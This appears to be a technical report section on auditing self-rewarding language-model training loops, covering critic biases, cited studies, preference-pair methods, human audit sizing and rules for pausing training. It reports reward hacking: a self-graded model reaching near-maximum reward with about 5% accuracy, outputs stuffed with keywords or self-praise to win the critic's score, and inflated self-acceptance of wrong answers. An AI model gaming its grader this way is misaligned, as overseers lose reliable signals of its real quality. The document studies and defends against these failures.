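The win rate rose in every round, but the critic agreed with human rankings no more at the end than at the start. The human test set had 580 ranked answers to 190 prompts, or very roughly 600 comparisons, so each agreement figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. Chance could explain much of the drop in agreement after round 2, but the team suspects that the test answers, which come from Open Assistant, had become too different from the ones the model was used to judging. The last two rounds trained the model only to answer prompts, but the critic shares its weights, so its judgments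 could have changed too.

GPT-4 picks the winners on AlpacaEval 2, so the rising win rate does not show that people liked the later answers better. On pairs the critic selected, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% before the loop to 64.5% after round 4. This small rise may be noise, but it would also fit a critic drifting towards GPT-4's preferences. The team could have settled the question by collecting new human preferences between successive versions of the model, but did not.

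### Faults, signs, tests and remedies

| Fault | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias | Answers grow in every round | Check whether length still predicts people's choices once the critic's scores are taken into account | Choose the shorter of two nearly equal answers, or adjust scores to fit human choices |
| Position bias | The first or second answer wins far more than half the time | Judge each pair in both orders and count reversals | Average the two orders, or drop pairs that reverse |
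| Score inflation | Scores bunch near the maximum and ties multiply | Rescore the same old answers in every round | Compare answers directly, or use a finer scale |
| Preference for the model's own style | Stock phrases spread through the answers | Add answers from other writers, hide who wrote what, and compare the critic's choices with people's | Mechanical checks and written bans |
| Inherited annotator bias | People outside the original group keep rejecting the same kind of verdict | Collect labels from a different group | New labels or guidelines |
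| Preferred and rejected answers too alike | The quality gap within pairs shrinks | Have one outside judge score pairs from every round | Take rejected answers from an earlier model |

Longer answers can be mistaken for better ones. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran three rounds of ordinary Self-Rewarding on Mistral 7B Instruct. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers became 85% longer. After adjustment for length, the win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

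"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" controlled answer length by treating answers near the top score as equally good and choosing the shortest as the preferred answer. Suppose four answers score 4.8, 4.6, 4.1 and 3.0, and the top group covers the top 30% of the score range. The cut-off is 4.8 − 0.3 × 1.8, or 4.26, so the answer scoring 4.6 is preferred if it is shorter than the one scoring 4.8. The same rule picks the longest answer near the bottom score as the rejected one.

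A length penalty can also move a critic away from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six model judges with human ratings on two public datasets. All six scored long answers lower than people did. The team's statistical model assumes that

critic's score = β × human score + γ × length

where both scores are hidden quantities estimated from the ratings. A negative γ means that the critic values length less than people do, and a length penalty would then widen the gap. None of these judges had trained on its own verdicts, so a critic in a loop may behave differently. The developer should estimate γ before correcting for length. A simpler correction, which only rescales the critic's scores to fit human ratings, already improved the judges with between 20 and 320 human labels.

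Position bias is easy to test without people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), judges compared every pair of six answers to each question, in both orders. When one model had written all six, as in a self-critique loop, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Having judges write a rubric first reduced this kind of inconsistency by 16%. A low reversal rate doesn't prove good judgment, though, because a critic that always picks the longer answer never reverses its choice when the order changes.

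Score inflation is worst when the model's own grade is its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained a Llama model this way on one-sentence summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When the model still graded itself but its reward came from an outside measure, it overrated its summaries by about 0.55 instead of 0.92. The experiments used only two small models, but this comparison separates the effect of rewarding the grade from ordinary overconfidence.

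If inflation raises every score by half a point, the ranking stays the same. But if good and very good answers both get 5, the scores no longer show which is better. Kimi K2's critic avoids this problem by comparing answers directly. For critics that give scores, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale and averages over the critic's uncertainty. If a critic gives a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to 80, the answer gets 86. An answer with a 50–50 split gets 85, so the two no longer tie. With a Llama 70B judge, these two changes together reduced contradictions between scores and direct comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs.

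Style is harder to control because training can find any phrase that raises the critic's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of keywords the critic scored highly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the model in training added praise for its own output, so the team based part of the reward on a rule-based check. Kimi K2's ban on self-praise has the same purpose, but a ban covers only tricks that someone has already noticed.

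A critic from another developer may be a weak safeguard against drift. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model trained on its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A Gemma critic accepted 92% of the wrong answers, and a Llama critic accepted 57%. Even when all three critics had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed.

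Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and the gap was far smaller when the model could reason. When the critic had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed one, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. This method works for mathematics, but a critic can't check a condolence letter this way because there is no single correct letter to compare it with.

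A critic can pass every automatic test and still carry bias inherited from its annotators. Seed-swap tests can reveal this bias before the loop starts, but once it is running the developer needs judgments from people outside the original group. If nurses supplied the seed labels, nurses auditing the critic may approve verdicts that lawyers would reject. The developer then has to decide whose judgment should count and buy labels from those people. The critic may also need fresh supervised fine-tuning, which worked better than DPO in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

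### Two remedies from 2025

DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it stalls when they become too alike. The size and direction of each update depend on

β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇ log p(preferred) − ∇ log p(rejected)]

Here β is a fixed setting and m measures how far training has already separated the two answers. Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make that answer more probable. When the two answers are nearly identical, these changes almost cancel, however confident the critic is in its choice.

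*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds of Self-Rewarding. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in every round, so changes in the model's own critic cannot explain the result.

Their method builds preference pairs using answers from older and newer versions of the model. The rejected answer comes from the initial model if its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. The method also trains a temporary next version and uses that version's best answer as the preferred one if the current critic scores it higher than the current model's best. Each round needs two training runs, so the team compared two rounds of their method with four ordinary rounds. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a win rate of 29.4%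 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for Self-Rewarding.

Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, which alone brought the win rate to 29.1% after four rounds. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method's advantage was less than one point. The method depends on ordinary Self-Rewarding producing some improvement, and it doesn't improve the critic. Replacing the critic with a stronger outside one improved both versions of the loop. If the critic has chosen the wrong winner, clearer pairs can make matters worse, because the model learns the mistake more efficiently.

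Zhou and colleagues studied whether the labels are reliable. A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit critic, which scores an answer higher the more its probability has risen relative to a reference model. During Self-Rewarding, this implicit critic disagreed with the model's stated judgments on about half of all pairs, which is the rate expected by chance.

They trained the two critics to agree, and used a pair of answers for DPO only when the critics agreed on it. They averaged the stated judgment over two prompt wordings and both answer orders, and added a length penalty in later rounds. Over three rounds, Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary Self-Rewarding ended where it started, at 10.7%. Answers doubled in length despite the penalty. On RewardBench, verdicts the critics shared were more accurate than either critic's verdicts alone,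 but the team did not check shared verdicts against new human labels on the model's own answers. Two critics in one model can make the same mistake, and training them to agree may spread one critic's mistake to the other.

### Auditing with fresh human labels

The surest way to check whether a critic still agrees with people is to have people label answers it is judging now. Old test labels become less useful once someone has tuned the critic to match them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a team that adjusted a critic's prompt until it agreed with 80% of human labels on a small set of software projects, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 projects.

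An audit should randomly sample the pairs compared in the loop's latest round. Most of the human labels should go to pairs used for training, because the critic's errors on those pairs change the model. A smaller sample of ties and discarded pairs can show whether the critic misses differences that people notice.

Annotators should not see the critic's verdict, its reasons or which version of the model wrote each answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows the harm of breaking this rule. In its experiment, 410 annotators tagged themes in excerpts from community conversations, some unaided and some with GPT-4's suggestions on the screen. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the majority's tags.

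GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing tags, was 0.47 against tags that people chose unaided and 0.79 against tags they chose after seeing its suggestions. The score rose because people adopted many of the suggestions, not because the suggestions had changed. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but were no faster. An audit that asks people to approve or correct the critic's verdicts will probably overstate the critic's accuracy too, although choosing between two answers is a different task from tagging, and experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

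The annotators can use a search engine to check facts, but not the language models that Skywork's annotators used, because an audit needs independent human judgment.

At least two people should label each pair separately, because the critic's agreement rate means little until it is compared with how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on 66% of pairs, the rate Feng and colleagues cite for one earlier dataset, then a critic that agrees with each of them on 65% is about as close to either person as they are to each other. If they agree on 80%, the same 65% is a serious warning.

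Agreement can also fall because the pairs have become harder. In a small test by Feng and colleagues, graduate-level annotators took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers from the same model and 7.3 minutes to compare answers from models of differing ability. The audit can account for this by having the starting critic judge the same new pairs. If both critics agree with people less often than in the last audit, the pairs may just be harder. If the current critic does clearly worse than the starting one, its judgment has drifted.

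### How many labels an audit needs

For a random sample of n labelled pairs and an agreement rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the critic agrees with 80% of 400 human labels, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 76% and 84%. With 100 labels at the same agreement rate, the margin is 7.8 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many labels. If the developer splits 400 labels evenly among four kinds of task, each kind has only 100, which is enough to detect a large drop in agreement on creative writing but not a slow decline. A second label on each pair shows how often people agree with each other, but it doesn't count as a new pair.

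Comparing two critics is more precise when both judge the same pairs than when each has a separate audit. With separate audits of 400 pairs each and agreement near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points. It falls to about 3.8 points when both critics judge the same 400 pairs and disagree with each other on 15% of them. This is another reason to keep the starting critic available.

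The critic can also help estimate how often people prefer the new model's answers to the old model's. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) combines model ratings of every item with human ratings of a random subset. Suppose the critic compares 4,000 pairs of old and new answers and picks the new one 70% of the time. On a random 300 of those pairs that people also review, the critic picks the new answer 69% of the time and people pick it 59% of the time. The critic's rate is 10 points too high on that subset, so the corrected estimate for all 4,000 is 60%.

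Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

N is the number of items the model rates, and n* is the number of human reviews that would be needed without it. R² measures how well the model's ratings predict human ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In Kim's example, n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, so 65 human reviews are enough.

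A typical critic saves fewer reviews. If old and new answers win equally often, 80% agreement corresponds to an R² of 0.36. For n* = 400 and N = 4,000, the formula then gives 266 reviews, a third fewer than 400. Having the critic rate more pairs can't bring the number below 400 × (1 − 0.36), or 256. The formula also assumes a slightly refined correction, in which each verdict counts as a probability of winning instead of a certain win.

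Kim warns that an overestimated R² leads to too few human reviews. The risk is greater with a drifting critic, because an R² measured before the loop may no longer hold. The method also assumes that human ratings are a reliable standard, which is least true on matters of taste. It saves few human reviews when the goal is to audit the critic itself, because the developer would need some other way to predict which verdicts people will reject.

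### When to pause the loop

Before the first round, the developer should set the rules for pausing, so that a promising benchmark score can't influence them. The automatic tests take little compute and can run every round. A human audit should follow the first round, since Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge had already drifted badly by then. Later audits can be less frequent if nothing has changed. The thresholds below are starting points, not established standards.

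1. **The critic has become worse than its starting version.** Pause if it agrees with people less often on the same new pairs, by more than the margin of error.
2. **People do not share the critic's view of progress.** Pause if the critic clearly prefers the new model's answers to the previous round's and people do not. With 400 comparisons, people need to choose the new answers about 55% of the time before the developer can be confident of an improvement.
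3. **Rewards rise while accuracy falls.** A hidden set of questions with known answers can reveal this at almost no cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply late in training as the reward kept rising. Giving the critic known answers for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.
4. **An automatic test changes suddenly.** Pause if the share of wins for the first position moves by 10 percentage points, or if average scores on a fixed set of old answers rise by 0.3 on a five-point scale. The first of these limits would have stopped Meta-Rewarding after one round.

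If four independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm in about 19% of rounds. A critic that fails a human audit by a lot doesn't need a second sample. If it fails only narrowly, collecting another 400 labels is cheaper than discarding a good round, and reduces the margin of error at 80% agreement to 2.8 points.

After a confirmed failure, the developer should return to the last version of the critic that passed and read the pairs on which people and the critic disagreed. If the people agreed with each other, new labels on similar pairs, plus some on randomly chosen pairs, are likely to help. If the people were also divided, it is better to clarify the guideline before collecting more labels. To fix position bias or problems with ties, the developer usually needs to change the judging procedure rather than collect new labels.

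Audit labels can go into the critic's training data, but the loop should restart only when the retrained critic passes an audit on new pairs.
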